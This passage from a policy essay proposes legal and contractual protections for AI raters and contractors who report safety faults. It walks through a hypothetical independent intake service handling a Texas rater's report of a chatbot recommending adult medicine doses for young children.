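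The commission can fine a contractor that retaliates. It can also fine the operator or suspend its license, which gives the operator a reason to monitor its contractors. No US developer needs a license to train or release an AI model, so an AI regulator would have no license to suspend. The commission's rule protects employees, so a similar rule for AI might not protect a rater who is truly self-employed.

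### The July 2026 amendments

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill still before Congress, covers contractors but binds only companies that pay them. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, proposed two changes to its scope. The first would protect any "person" to whom an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The second would expand "employer" to include any entity whose contract lets it influence that person's work for the developer, whether or not it pays that person.

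Under these changes, a developer could not legally tell a vendor to drop a rater for making a protected report. It also could not close an unpaid tester's account for that reason if the tester had a written agreement. "Person" includes organizations, so an evaluator could sue if a developer ended their partnership in retaliation. The evaluator might not win much money, because the bill's main payment is twice the lost wages and an unpaid partnership involves no wages. An order restoring access would be worth more. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to protect a whistleblower's position while her case is pending.

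They would also have courts presume retaliation if a company acts against someone within 90 days of their protected report. Appen dismissed Ed Stackhouse 16 days after he wrote to the Senate. If such a law had covered his letter, Appen would have had to prove that it dismissed him for another reason.

Developers could respond by giving fewer outsiders written access. The amendments also don't mention people working abroad. US courts normally presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States, so a rater in Nairobi would probably gain nothing from the amendments.

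### Contract terms, a button and independent advice

A developer can use contracts to extend a reporting route to vendors' workers abroad, including those in Nairobi. Vendors already have to pass secrecy terms down to their workers, and a developer could require them to pass down permission to report in the same way. CIRAS already sets similar terms for its members, who must authorize protected disclosures to CIRAS, tell staff about the service and not try to find out who used it. An AI version might read: "The vendor will let everyone who works on the project, including freelancers, report safety concerns to the intake service. It will tell them how, will not try to identify them, and will put this clause in its own contracts."

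Third parties can't enforce the CIRAS terms, so a worker couldn't sue if her employer broke them by trying to identify her. CIRAS also warns that British whistleblower law may not help if the company she reported, rather than her employer, harms her. The AI clause should therefore let workers enforce it against both the vendor and the developer. It should also set a fixed payment for a breach, because ending the vendor's contract would punish the workers too.

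The easiest place to report a fault is the rating tool. A button could record the prompt, the answer and the model version, so the rater would not have to copy them. CIRAS's *Research investigates the reporting gap* similarly recommends sparing track workers from coding and classifying their own reports. But the vendor or developer runs the tool and could log who pressed the button. A safer design would show a short reference code on every task, whether or not anyone wants to report it. The rater could note the code and enter it later on an independent website, using her own phone.

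Existing independent services mainly give advice. AIWI runs Third Opinion, where insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. AIWI also helps insiders find lawyers, often free of charge, and offers grants for their legal defense. A rater could use Third Opinion to ask whether a dose is dangerous, but it isn't designed to collect reports from hundreds of raters and demand an answer from the developer. The EU's whistleblower tool takes reports, but the regulator that runs it is concerned with breaches of the AI Act.

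### One report from start to finish

Suppose several developers and vendors fund an independent intake service and accept the clause above. Four times in two weeks, Rosa, a freelance rater in Texas, has seen a chatbot recommend adult doses of medicine for small children. She knows only the project's nickname.

On Monday evening Rosa enters the four task codes on the service's website, describes the answers in her own words and leaves a phone number. One of three intake staff calls her back. He tells her that a court could order the service to reveal what it holds, just as it could order CIRAS to, and gives her a dated receipt. The service can identify the developer without telling Rosa, because member vendors have told it which client is behind each nickname.

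To hide the reporter's identity, the intake worker rewrites the report without her name, vendor, dates or codes. Removing the codes matters as much as removing her name, because the vendor could identify her by looking them up in its task logs.

**Pooling.** An analyst finds four reports from the past month that resemble the new one. Two of them said only that the model was bad at medicine, and a quick test had found nothing. Read together, the five reports suggest that the errors concern young children. The intake staff compare the codes and confirm that the reports are about different answers. As the earlier example of 1,000 raters showed, a fault that about 49 people have seen may produce only five reports.

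**Technical triage.** An engineer and a children's pharmacist write 200 new questions about medicines for young children and put them to the same version of the model, which the developer has agreed to make available. Fourteen of the answers, or 7%, recommend a dangerous dose. If about one in 140 of all the model's answers concerns children's medicines, that is compatible with a fault in only 1 of every 2,000 answers overall. If the new questions had not reproduced the fault, the service could have asked the developer for all of that month's medical answers, to avoid pointing to Rosa's.

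**Notice.** On Wednesday the service sends the result directly to the developer's safety staff, bypassing the vendor and the manager who buys the vendor's ratings. The service includes 100 of the 200 questions and withholds the rest, so that it can later use them to check whether the developer has fixed the fault or only the answers to the questions it saw.

The developer has two working days to block the dangerous answers and 15 to explain a lasting fix. The service then runs the other 100 questions. It tells Rosa the outcome and, if she has no further concerns, destroys her details.

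**Escalation.** If the developer misses a deadline, the service writes to the developer's board and then to an authority. The authority depends on where the developer sells the model and whether it may have broken a law. The service sends Rosa's name only if she agrees. She may want to, because her vendor can deny retaliating against her if it doesn't know she reported anything.

| Step | Who acts | What they hold | What they don't get |
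|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt and removal of identity | Three intake staff | Rosa's name, number, task codes and description; the client's name | Her vendor's logs |
| Pooling | Analyst | Five rewritten reports; the client's name | Names, codes, vendors |
| Technical triage | Engineer and pharmacist | Description of the fault, access to the model, all 200 questions and answers | Names, codes, vendors |
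| Notice and deadline | Developer's safety staff | The finding, the failure rate and 100 questions | Names, codes, vendors, the other 100 questions |
| Escalation | Board, then an authority | The finding, the full tests and the developer's replies | Names, unless the raters agree |

The service shares none of this with the vendor. If the developer asks the vendor to retrain its raters on medical answers, the vendor may guess that someone reported a problem, but it would have to suspect everyone who rates medical answers.

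### Objections to the design

Some companies would expect many weak reports, which was one argument for leaving contractors out of California's SB 53. NASA took in about 408 reports per working day in 2023, and over its history it has issued roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Many of the other reports were still useful as entries in its database. CIRAS likewise advises treating lower-level concerns as intelligence, "not noise". An AI service could test possible threats to life immediately and hold minor oddities until a second report arrived. It would still need money for qualified staff. NASA's analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and most raters' reports would need someone equally expert in the subject of the answer being rated.

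Developers will also worry about leaked secrets. In this design Rosa reveals very little, because nobody can interpret the codes without the logs, and the service promises its members confidentiality, as CIRAS does. But the service would know which developers use which vendors and have access to unreleased models, so rivals and hackers would be interested in it.

LawAI suggests that a government reporting office would partly address the concern about secrets, especially if it were the only route the law protected. Making it the only protected route would reassure developers but leave a whistleblower with no protected alternative if the office did nothing. With a private service, US trade-secret immunity might cover a report of a suspected crime that the service forwards to an official, but not Rosa's concern about doses alone, so she depends on the developer's permission in the contract.

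A report about a toxic gas would be harder to handle than one about children's medicines, because even the specialists' test questions could be dangerous. The service could let one cleared chemist run the questions on the developer's machines and keep only the result. It should then privately warn the other members, whose models may have the same fault, before releasing a general description. It could not publish a searchable database as NASA does.

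A vendor could obstruct the route by hiding the codes or hinting that people who use the service get less work. The service could look for this by comparing how many reports come from each vendor. If other vendors' raters send an average of two reports a year per 100 people, a vendor with 300 raters should have about six a year, and would have none by chance only about once in 400 years. A year without reports would justify asking the vendor's workers, away from their managers, whether they know about the service. This check would fail if the vendor refused to join the service, so developers would have to make membership a condition of the contract. They may be reluctant to pay for a service that finds fault with their models.

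The most serious objection is that the route lacks an authority with power to act, and the design only partly answers it. NASA has no authority to fix problems either, but it sends alerts to bodies that do, including the FAA. In the EU, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk once a model is on the market. No US agency has a comparable general power over AI models. The route would therefore work best for faults that a developer would want to fix if it knew about them, which may well include wrong doses for children.

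It would work worst if the developer knew about the danger and had decided to release the model anyway. The service could then publish the missed deadline and a description of the risk, if its members had agreed to that in advance. Rosa could also go public herself, but the federal bill would not protect her if she did. Gitau and colleagues would add that protection, under conditions much like those in the EU directive.
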